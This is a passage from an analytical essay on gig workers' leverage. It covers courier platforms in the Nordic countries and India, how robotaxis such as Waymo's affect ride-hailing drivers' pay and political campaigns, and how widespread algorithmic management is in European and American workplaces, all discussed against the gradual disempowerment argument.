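The differences are real, but researchers deliberately looked for some of them. The Nordic team chose three companies because they employed couriers in different ways, and the German team wanted a company with a works council. Their studies show that looser or more protective arrangements can exist, but not how common they are. A fair count would record the rules of every platform in a set of countries each year.

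Comparing only the platforms that still operate in a country can also mislead us, because it leaves out those that left. Suppose five platforms enter a country, its laws restrict their usual controls, and three leave. The two that remain will look lenient, although most of the companies found the rules intolerable. But customers can still order meals from those two, so tight control was not essential to the service, even if most companies preferred it.

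The exits in the Nordic study do not fit the erosion reading. Foodora, which used freelancers and ranked them, closed in Denmark in 2024 after about 18 months. Just Eat, which employed its couriers, and Wolt, which had looser rules, had both been there longer. Just Eat left Norway in 2022, about a year after arriving, because it did not win enough customers. Foodora blamed the economy for its exit. Late entry into a crowded market is a likelier cause of both failures than how the companies treated their couriers.

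Better conditions might also reflect a shortage of workers, as the mismatch reading predicts. Thelen suggests that platforms should struggle to find drivers where wages are fairly equal, because fewer people will work for modest pay. India has many more people than Norway with few other ways to earn a living. Kumar and Narayanan cite a survey of food couriers in which about a third had been unemployed before joining, for an average of 5.4 months. This difference in the supply of workers could account for much of the gap in conditions between Norway and India.

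A shortage of couriers cannot easily explain why Just Eat and Wolt treated couriers differently in the same Danish cities, or why Instacart was stricter than DoorDash. The Nordic countries may not be so short of couriers either. Just over half of the couriers in the Nordic study came from abroad, and AlgorithmWatch reports that recent immigrants delivering food in Finland were afraid to speak out and had few other job opportunities.

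Food delivery also faces unusually little foreign competition. A platform in Delhi cannot deliver a meal in Oslo, however cheaply it manages its couriers. If Norway makes every platform pay for waiting time, they all face the same cost, and customers pay more or order less. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country protecting human influence will fall behind others that do not. Food delivery creates little of that pressure, so differences between countries in how platforms control couriers are weaker evidence against the argument than the same differences among exporters would be.

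Slow convergence seems unlikely to explain the differences between countries, because companies often change their app rules. Wolt had at least four years in Denmark and Norway to discover any decisive advantage in preventing couriers from declining orders before the Nordic interviews ended.

Employment status could take much longer to converge because it involves contracts, unions and courts. Some pressure may also favour direct employment. Wolt says it directly employs some couriers in Germany, Finland and Norway to meet local requirements. The Nordic study describes Wolt's Norwegian couriers as entirely freelance, possibly because the two accounts refer to different years.

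A company can also keep a collective agreement while giving more and more of the work to people the agreement does not cover. One Foodora freelancer said that freelancers got the short trips while employees got the long ones, and an employee wanted the company to get rid of the freelancers. The share of deliveries that employees make each year would therefore be a better measure of slow convergence than whether the agreement still exists.

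## What happens to drivers' leverage when cars drive themselves

Foodora could give deliveries to freelancers outside its collective agreement, but it still needed a person to make each delivery. Ride-hailing companies may eventually not need drivers at all. Drivers' implicit influence and the force of their strikes both depend on companies needing them, so replacing them with robotaxis (self-driving taxis) is the closest gig work comes to the central mechanism of gradual disempowerment.

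### A bargaining example

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. Let p be the fare for a trip and r the least a driver will accept for it. Let c be what the same trip would cost the company with a robotaxi, and b the driver's bargaining share, the fraction of the gain from hiring her that she manages to win. Her pay is then

r + b(min(p, c) − r)

The most the company would pay her is min(p, c), the smaller of the fare and the robotaxi's cost. Without robotaxis, the company could pay her up to the whole fare before it lost money on the trip, but with them it would not pay her more than a robotaxi costs.

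Suppose the fare is $20, the driver will accept as little as $10, and her bargaining share is 0.3. Without robotaxis, she earns $10 + 0.3 × ($20 − $10), or $13.

| Per trip | No robotaxis | Robotaxi costs $14 | Robotaxi costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay | $13 | $11.20 | $10 |
| Company keeps if she drives | $7 | $8.80 | $10 |
| Company keeps if she refuses | $0 | $6 | $10 |
| Company's loss if she refuses | $7 | $2.80 | $0 |

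A robotaxi that costs $14 a trip cuts the driver's pay by 14%, but it cuts the company's loss when she refuses to work by 60%. Drivers could therefore lose most of the leverage a strike gives them while their pay still looked fairly healthy. If the robotaxi costs $10 a trip, the company loses nothing when the driver stays home. Below $10, the company hires no drivers, because the robotaxi costs less than the lowest pay she would accept.

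The example assumes that the company has a robotaxi ready for every trip. A company with 100 robotaxis and 1,000 drivers could not meet a city's demand on a Friday night if the drivers went on strike, however cheap each robotaxi was. The company might also choose to keep relying on drivers, because an idle robotaxi costs its owner money, whereas platforms generally pay nothing for an idle driver. It might buy enough cars for a quiet Tuesday and call on drivers at busy times. Drivers would then lose steady daytime work but keep some leverage at weekends.

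In many cities a competitor owns the robotaxis, and they affect drivers by lowering fares instead. If the competitor forces Uber to cut its fare from $20 to $14, the formula again gives the driver $11.20. But a strike against Uber would send its passengers to the competitor, and some might not come back. That risk would give Uber an extra reason to settle and drivers an extra reason not to strike.

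### Robotaxis in late 2026

The main American robotaxi operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month, The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* reported that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and was providing 500,000 rides a week. Uber was reporting 300 million trips a week worldwide, including deliveries, or 600 for every Waymo ride.

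Waymo's growth has been fast but uneven. Its weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. It planned to reach a million by the end of the year, according to Money.bg's *Хиляди съкратени на Запад карат за Uber. Роботакситата започват да ги притискат*, but judging by the September figure, it seems to have made little progress over the summer.

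California's regulator collects firmer numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses them to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But its total for July to September was 3% below the previous quarter's, possibly because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

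National totals understate the pressure on some drivers, because Waymo concentrates on a few cities. The research firm Yipit estimated from emailed receipts that in June 2026 Waymo took 15% of passengers' spending on ride-hailing in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix, according to Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber*. The estimates cover only trips that start and end where Waymo operates. Waymo's shares were one to three percentage points lower than in January, perhaps because it had expanded into areas where it was not yet popular. In a survey by USC Schaeffer, a University of Southern California research centre, only 5% of Angelenos had taken a driverless ride in the past year, while 28% had used a service with a driver.

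Uber is Waymo's partner as well as its rival. In Austin, Waymo has operated through Uber since March 2025, according to Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025). Uber can therefore fill some trips there with either a driver or a robotaxi.

Robotaxis are also still rare outside the United States. Companies had about 8,000 in commercial service worldwide at the end of 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

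### What has happened to drivers' pay

Most of the evidence comes from Gridwise, the earnings-tracking app whose records An and colleagues used in Seattle. Gridwise compared median figures for July 2024 and July 2025 in four robotaxi cities and nationwide.

| | Start of robotaxi service | Hourly pay | Trips per hour | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | March 2025 | −5.3% | +1.3% | −7.0% |
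| Los Angeles | November 2024 | −4.7% | −9.9% | −18.4% |
| Phoenix | October 2020 | −3.8% | +0.9% | −9.0% |
| San Francisco | Expanded in June 2024 | −6.9% | −5.1% | +7.8% |
| United States | | +1.0% | −2.7% | +8.0% |

Drivers' hourly pay fell in all four cities while it rose nationally. If robotaxis were taking passengers, drivers should also have completed fewer trips per hour, but trips per hour fell faster than they did nationally only in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Waymo had been running a full commercial service in Phoenix for almost five years, so its arrival there cannot explain a drop in the latest year. Los Angeles fits the theory best, although protests there that summer reduced Waymo's ridership and may have reduced drivers' trips too.

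A later analysis by Gridwise (2026) added Atlanta and data up to the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell by 5.3% in the five robotaxi cities and 2.6% nationwide. Hourly pay fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but rose by about 2% nationwide.

However, the newest figures, from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, show that platforms' median take rate fell by 17.6% in the five cities between spring 2024 and spring 2026 and rose by 6.9% elsewhere. In San Francisco it fell from 19.0% to 10.2%. Passengers there still paid a median of $16.95, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter.

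The driver's bargaining share is fixed in the bargaining example, so the example does not predict this result. A company that is losing passengers to a rival may offer drivers a larger share to keep waiting times short. Uber and Lyft therefore seem to have responded to the competition partly by accepting lower margins. California's looser insurance requirements may also have lowered their costs, but the same requirements applied in Los Angeles, where the take rate fell by only 3.3%.

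Drivers may not keep these gains. Average bonuses in the robotaxi cities rose from 50 cents to $1.43 a trip, but platforms can easily withdraw bonuses, as Uber did after the 2021 shortage. The higher quarterly earnings in San Francisco may also reflect longer hours. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports from Gridwise data that drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay there too, though the union is not a neutral source.

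Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from everything else that changed in these cities. Its figures also leave out people who have given up driving, and that may be the main effect. Gad Allon, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Business Insider that a 15% market share was a serious shock to drivers. He thinks the shock is hard to see because drivers work fewer hours or stop logging on rather than being laid off. Uber's chief executive says the company is recruiting fewer drivers in some cities with robotaxis. That helps to protect the pay of the drivers who remain, so pay could hold steady even as the number of drivers falls.

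Waymo's gradual spread across California should allow a better test. Researchers could compare drivers who work mainly in newly served districts with those in districts Waymo has not reached, and count how many in each group stop driving.

### Drivers take the fight to government

A strike against Uber or Lyft does not stop Waymo's cars, and a contract with those two companies does not bind Waymo. Drivers have therefore asked governments to keep robotaxis out or make them more expensive to run.

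Drivers in California have mostly argued about safety. In January 2026, about two dozen drivers and supporters protested outside the state regulator's offices in San Francisco, according to The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*. Waymo's cars had blocked streets there during a power cut the month before. In March, several dozen members and allies of the California Gig Workers Union rallied for a state bill, SB 1246, according to La Opinión's *Conductores sindicalizados impulsan proyecto de ley contra vehículos autónomos en California* (2026). The union's director demanded one human supervisor for every three vehicles and said he had heard that 30 people in San Francisco were monitoring thousands of vehicles.

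Such a rule would give drivers back some economic leverage by political means. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour and each of the three cars completes two trips an hour, supervision adds $5 to the cost of every trip. In the bargaining example, the robotaxi's cost would rise from $10 to $15, and the driver's pay from $10 to $11.50. But at 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would pay about $130 million a year for supervision, giving it a strong reason to seek the rule's repeal.

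In August, the regulator approved Waymo's expansion into several more Californian counties over the objections of unions and safety advocates. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I feel safer around a Waymo.’* (2026) describes some of the 29 organisations that had supported the company. One supporter, a legally blind woman in San Francisco, had taken 644 Waymo rides and said she felt safer from sexual assault without a driver. The California Bicycle Coalition thought the cars might make roads safer for cyclists. Jedlička predicts this kind of countermobilisation, and these supporters have reasons for backing Waymo that do not depend on its money.

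Drivers have done better in states where Waymo had no established service. In spring 2026, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision legalising driverless ride-hailing from an economic development bill after labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, met a senior state official. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the Boston Globe for this account. New York's governor also withdrew a proposal for robotaxi pilots outside New York City after pressure from unions and drivers, Money.bg reported. The Massachusetts dispute continued into the autumn, when drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge and several groups testified to a transportation committee (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

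Drivers have also gained support from Uber, which has sided with a union to slow driverless cars. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, attributes this to Uber's rivalry with Waymo. But Uber also works with Waymo, so drivers cannot assume that it will stay on their side. It could change its position once it has enough robotaxis on its own app.

### Whether political leverage outlasts economic leverage

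Timing may explain much of the difference between California and the two eastern states. Thelen argued that politicians do not want to take away a service people have come to rely on. Thousands of Californians already relied on Waymo when the regulator decided, but few people in Massachusetts and New York did. If timing is the reason, drivers have the most political leverage before robotaxis arrive, which is also when companies need drivers most.

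Drivers in Massachusetts and New York won while people still drove nearly all ride-hailing trips there, so their victories do not show that political leverage outlasts economic leverage. Clearer evidence would come from a city where robotaxis carried most passengers and former drivers still won compensation, retraining or a limit on the number of cars.

Former drivers would still be able to vote, but they might be much less organised. The App Drivers Union represents about 70,000 active drivers, so people who stop driving leave the group it bargains for. If 50,000 of them stopped over ten years, the union would have fewer members to bring to a rally and probably less money. A slow decline without layoffs would also give the public no single event to be angry about.

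Other workers can make up for some of this loss. Unions outside ride-hailing joined the campaigns in Massachusetts and New York, and their members still do work that employers need. An occupation that has lost its economic leverage can therefore get political support from occupations that have kept theirs. But the gradual disempowerment argument is about a time when most occupations would have lost their leverage, so few could provide that support.

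### Slow rollout and the work that remains

Robotaxi rides may not overtake human-driven rides in the United States until about 2041, according to an S&P Global estimate cited by Gridwise. By then, most of today's drivers will have stopped for other reasons, since many drive for only a few months.

Cost is one obstacle for robotaxis. S&P thinks robotaxi companies probably need to charge about $1 a mile to make a profit at scale, compared with about $3.25 for a ride with a driver. Robotaxis now probably cost between 77 cents and $2 a mile to run, according to The Daily Upside. Empty driving makes each ride more expensive. From July to September 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

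If fares did fall to $1 a mile, the effect on drivers could be severe. A six-mile ride that costs about $20 at $3.25 a mile would cost about $6 in a robotaxi, well below the $10 that the driver in the example would accept. Drivers would then find work only where or when robotaxis were unavailable.

Robotaxis also create some jobs. Former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to Landymore's *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that gig workers can earn up to $80 for towing a stranded Waymo, and that others get paid to close doors passengers leave open. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California from July to September, or about four times per 100 rides. Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, notes in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare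 Employment* (2025) that people easily forget what drivers provide besides driving.

These jobs would probably be far fewer than the ones they replaced. A George Washington University study found that the transition to robotaxis could cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. Some of the remaining workers might have more leverage than a driver has now, because a strike by a few dozen remote staff could leave a large fleet without help. But the company could hire remote staff in another city or country, and it would have a strong reason to make the cars less dependent on them. People paid a small fee to close car doors would have almost no leverage.

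### Losing one job and losing all economic leverage

Many drivers could move to other work, as some taxi drivers did when Uber arrived. *Driving the Gig Economy*, a study of American tax records, found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the trade after ride-hailing reached their city. High earners were little affected. It also found that people who had lost other jobs saw ride-hailing as a much better fallback than driving a taxi. Robotaxis therefore threaten work that many people fall back on when they lose a job.

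Delivery is an obvious next step for someone who already has a car, but it may soon be automated too. DoorDash announced a partnership with Waymo in October 2025, and other companies are testing delivery drones and wheeled robots.

In the bargaining example, the least a driver will accept, r, depends largely on what she could earn elsewhere. If she could earn the equivalent of $10 a trip in another job, robotaxis can reduce her earnings by at most the extra $3 she makes by driving, because she would switch jobs before accepting less than $10. Suppose AI has also reduced demand for workers in warehouses, shops and call centres, so that she would accept $4. With robotaxis at $10 a trip, she keeps her driving job but earns $5.80 under the formula, less than half of what she earned before, and she cannot credibly threaten to leave. If robotaxis then fall below $4 a trip, she loses that job too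 and has little other work to turn to.

Robotaxis alone can destroy drivers' leverage over ride-hailing companies, but drivers would lose their leverage over employers in general only if AI replaced labour across most of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do this because it may compete with people at nearly every cognitive task, whereas earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work. A robotaxi on its own looks more like one of those earlier machines, since it does one job and the drivers it replaces can still do others.

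Displaced drivers' success in finding work over the next few years would not rule out gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. In that model, drivers could move into better-paid jobs for years before wages collapsed. A more informative test would use tax records to follow successive groups of workers who leave automated occupations and compare their later earnings with their old ones. If each group took longer to find work and accepted a larger pay cut than the last, workers in general would be losing leverage over employers.

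## How far gig platforms represent management by algorithm elsewhere

A driver who loses her work to robotaxis may look for a job in a warehouse, shop or office, where many employers also use software to manage their staff. The history of gig platforms is a rough guide to what those staff can expect if their employers use the software much as Uber does, but it may be little help otherwise.

### How many people do gig work

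The size of the gig workforce depends heavily on who is counted. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned the survey, which ran in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 2.9% of workers had earned any money through a platform in the previous 12 months, ranging from 0.8% in Slovenia to 4.7% in Italy. Platform work was the main job for only about a fifth of these people, or roughly 0.6% of all workers.

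Even that definition of a main job is broad. It includes anyone who works through a platform at least once a month and gets more than half of their income that way, so a student with no other earnings who delivers a few meals a month would qualify.

About 200 million people work in the EU, so 2.9% is roughly 6 million, far fewer than the Commission's 2021 estimate of 28 million. Survey methods may explain part of the gap. The Joint Research Centre's own earlier surveys used online panels, which Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues say tended to overestimate occasional platform work. But a telephone survey can undercount platform workers by missing recent migrants, who do much of the food delivery in some countries.

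Some estimates also include income from property. A woman who rents out her spare room through an app earns money from a platform, but no software assigns her jobs or times her work. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. Six of them drive or deliver as their main job, 24 more do so occasionally, and another 50 rent out rooms. Platform workers make up 0.6% of the town's adults if only main jobs count, 3% if occasional work is included, and 8% if renting out rooms is too. Estimates from bank records would have the same problem unless researchers separated driving income from rent. The period also matters because many drivers leave within months. Someone who drove only in January appears in a yearly count but not in December's.

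Gig workers are a small part of the workforce by any of the narrower definitions, so their treatment matters to the gradual disempowerment argument mainly if other workers are treated similarly.

### What employers count as algorithmic management

Software that does part of a manager's job is far more common than gig work. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The full results are in a 2025 paper by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*.

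| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any purpose | To instruct workers | To monitor workers | To evaluate workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it used any one of 15 tools, so these figures do not mean that 90% of American firms manage people as Uber does. Some of the tools are mundane, such as software that draws up work schedules or records working time. Others are much closer to what drivers experience, such as tools that track location, rank workers on a leaderboard or penalise poor performance. Across all the countries, only 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance, compared with 23% that used it to reward good performance. The OECD attributes the high overall rates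 to its broad definition.

The American results are also oddly uniform. More than three-quarters of managers said their firm had at least 10 of the 15 tools, and very few said it had fewer than 8. American firms may buy these tools in large packages, or managers may have said yes to most of the list without checking.

Counting the firms that use the software also exaggerates how many workers it affects. A company with 1,000 employees counts as an adopter even if it uses scheduling software for only 100 of them.

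The managers' answers about their own work contrast with Rosenblat and Stark's finding that nobody at Uber had a foreman's authority. Among managers who used the tools, 60% thought their decisions had improved, which they attributed to more information, faster decision-making and more autonomy. The OECD's summary does not give the number who reported more autonomy. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu also found that managers often reported higher job satisfaction.

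The survey could not include supervisors whose jobs had disappeared, so it probably overstates how well managers as a group have fared. About 28% of the managers surveyed said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. A manager who cannot follow the logic may be formally free to overrule the software but have no good basis for doing so.

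Staff opposition seems to have slowed adoption in some places. In the four European countries and Japan, staff resistance was the second most common reason firms gave for using none of the tools, after cost. In the United States, the second was a lack of skills. Managers at almost two-thirds of firms said the firm had consulted workers or their representatives about the tools. This gives some support to the resistance reading, because employees appear to have influenced some companies before the software arrived, whereas most drivers joined platforms that already used it.

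### What workers report

European workers report much less algorithmic management than employers do. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked people whether automatic systems sometimes did things that supervisors usually do, and counted data recording separately.

| What the software does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Records the hours they work | 37% |
| Sets their shifts | 24% |
| Assigns their tasks | 21% |
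| Awards points or prizes for performance | 13% |
| Ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions they must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts if their rating is too low | 7% |
| Sets the speed of their work | 5% |
| Uses customer ratings to assign work | 4% |

The software that people most associate with Uber is therefore the least common elsewhere. The share of workers reporting automatic cancellation of shifts, which comes closest to deactivation, ranged from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain. Workers may not know about all the software their employer uses, so the true figures could be higher.

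Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also looked for workers who faced several kinds of control at once. They found only about 2% under what they call full platformisation, in which software tracks workers' location and computer activity, directs their work and evaluates it. Another 7%, many of them in transport and manufacturing, had their location tracked and their work directed. A further 9%, mostly in offices, had their computer activity monitored and their work evaluated automatically.

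People who work through platforms report heavier surveillance than EU workers in general. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes a survey of online platform workers in which three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported surveillance of their screens. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, 12% of EU workers said their employer monitored their calls or emails, and 11% said it monitored their computer use. The questions differed, and screen surveillance applies more to remote freelancers than to drivers, but wording alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

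Algorithmic management seems to be spreading. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) argues that practices typical of gig work are "increasingly permeating the regular economy". In 2022, a Joint Research Centre survey found that software set the shifts of just over 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish workers. In 2024–25, a survey with similar questions found 23% and 32%. Differences between the two surveys could account for some of the rise.

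### Whether software goes with less discretion

The Joint Research Centre's survey asked people whether they could decide the order, methods and speed of their work. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues compared the answers of workers under different degrees of control, adjusting for country, industry, occupation, income and other differences.

Fully platformised workers scored 0.3 standard deviations lower on autonomy than people who used digital tools but faced no digital monitoring or algorithmic management. If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between ranking 50th and about 38th from the bottom among 100 workers. The gap was about a third as large for workers whose location the software tracked and whose work it directed. For monitored office workers, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

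Workers who used no digital tools also had less autonomy than the comparison group, by 0.17 standard deviations. Many jobs gave people little discretion before algorithmic management. A cleaner with a strict human supervisor may have less discretion than a clerk whose computer records every keystroke. The survey compares different people at one time, so it cannot show whether software reduced anyone's autonomy. Employers may have introduced the software mainly in jobs that were already tightly controlled.

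### Amazon's warehouses

Warehouses are among the best places to check whether employees fare better than drivers under similar software. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied Amazon's American warehouses. Cheon followed three online communities of workers over two years and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses. None of the interviewees was a manager, and people who join such communities may have stronger views about the job than their colleagues.

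Amazon measures many workers by their "rate", the number of items they handle per hour. In online discussions, workers said that new pickers, who fetch items from storage, had to pick more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season, or about one every nine seconds. Workers scan their badge, each item and each shelf, so the software can measure the time between scans. A low rate can lead to discipline or dismissal.

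These workers have less discretion than an Uber driver in some important ways. A picker who refused items or left early would risk her job, while a driver can turn down a trip or go home after one. Being employees has not given these workers that choice, just as it has not for Just Eat's couriers in Denmark.

Amazon workers have some experiences in common with drivers. Amazon did not tell all its workers how it tracked them, and one did not know that it counted his packages until managers told him his rate. Like drivers, workers had developed "tricks" for dealing with the system. But Cheon and Erickson found that these tricks mostly served management's interest in high productivity. They compare the tricks to the games that factory workers play to make dull work bearable. Such games can give workers a sense of control while helping the company meet its targets.

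The clearest difference between gig platforms and Amazon's warehouses is that the warehouses have managers on site. The software misses some work, such as clearing empty containers. One worker who trained colleagues had to enter a code by hand because the system would otherwise have shown her doing nothing. Managers scanned another worker's badge so that the computer would not mark her as off-task. An Uber driver with a similar problem might have received only template emails in reply. But Amazon's managers can also see each person's rate in real time, so a human boss can mean more supervision as well as more understanding.

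Cheon and Erickson expect other companies to follow Amazon, and note that some already boast of "Amazonifying" their operations. If competition forced rivals to copy Amazon's methods, that would support the erosion reading. But a company's boast is weak evidence of what it does. Amazon's warehouses may also not be typical today, because their technology is unusually advanced.

### Salaried offices

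Office work is harder to measure. Software can count keystrokes or record which websites someone visits, but it has been much less able to assess whether a contract is sound or a budget is sensible. An employer that rewarded keystrokes would get more typing, but not necessarily better contracts. This may be why heavily monitored office workers report about as much autonomy as others.

AI could weaken that protection if it becomes good at judging the quality of written work. So far, the AI that most office workers use does not manage them. About 30% of EU workers had used AI tools for work in the previous year, mostly chatbots for writing and translation. On average, they faced no more algorithmic management than people who used similar equipment without AI. Chatbots could also gradually disempower people if they handed over more and more of their judgement to them, but ride-hailing offers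 little evidence about this.

The table compares the three kinds of work. The entries describe what is usual, and each has exceptions.

| | Uber driver | Amazon warehouse worker | Salaried office worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Self-employed in many countries | Employee | Employee |
| Unions | Few had bargaining rights before 2026 | Unions exist, but coverage varies | Common in some countries and industries |
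| Turnover | Many leave within months | Interviewees had stayed from six months to five years | Heavily monitored staff stay about as long as others |
| What software can measure | Most of the trip | Items handled, but not teaching or clearing up | Hours and computer activity, but seldom quality |
| Human manager | Hard to reach | On site | Usually a named person |
| Hours | Driver chooses | Employer mostly sets them | Employer sets them, often with some flexibility |

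Unions do not necessarily keep this software out. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found slightly more algorithmic management in workplaces with a union, even after adjusting for firm size and industry. This may be because unionised workers know more about what their employer uses. Unions and works councils may also affect how a company uses the software more than whether it buys it. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that works councils help explain why Germany has relatively few workers under the more intensive kinds of control.

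### Which way gig work misleads

Gig workers have probably lost more control over their pay and job security than other workers have. Uber can set a new price for every trip because drivers have no agreed wage, whereas an employer usually cannot change a salary from day to day. Employees in much of Europe can also challenge an unfair dismissal. The difference is smaller in the United States, where employers can dismiss most staff without giving a reason. Supervisors have also declined less outside gig work, since ordinary firms have kept many managers and given them management software to use.

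The gig economy probably understates how much control workers can lose over their time and pace. A platform needs thousands of drivers to log on without being told to, so it has to leave them some freedom over when they work and which trips they take. An employer that has already bought eight hours of someone's day can use software to fill every minute of it. Drivers keep some freedom partly because of how platforms recruit labour, so we should not expect the same freedom wherever companies adopt similar software.

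Gig drivers' work seems to exaggerate how far algorithms manage most European employees today, because so few of those employees face the full set of controls. It is a better guide to manual jobs in which a phone or scanner directs the work. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, people whose only digital tool was a mobile device faced an average of 1.6 of the eight kinds of algorithmic management, compared with 0.9 for people who used only a computer. Long-distance lorry drivers may be closer still to gig drivers, since employers tracked the vehicles of about 60% of those surveyed.

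### Rules for every workplace

The EU's strictest rules on algorithmic management apply to platforms. If software flags a warehouse employee for dismissal, she doesn't have the rights that the Platform Work Directive gives a courier, and has to rely on the GDPR and her country's dismissal law.

The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) argues that the policy debate should extend to regular employees who work under similar systems. About 18% of EU workers face one of the three more intensive combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management. That is roughly six times the share who earn anything through platforms, and the two groups hardly overlap.

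The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has promised an initiative on algorithmic management and possible legislation on AI at work, after consultation with employers and unions. In 2025 there were still no binding rules from this commitment. According to the OECD, the options under discussion included a right to know about the software, protection for workers' data and a ban on collecting some kinds of data.

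The EU's AI Act regulates some workplace software, but only if it counts as AI, and the OECD points out that many management tools do not. A simple rule that cancels the shifts of anyone whose rating falls below 4.5 could cost a worker her income without involving any AI, so a law meant to protect employees from such decisions would have to cover ordinary software too.
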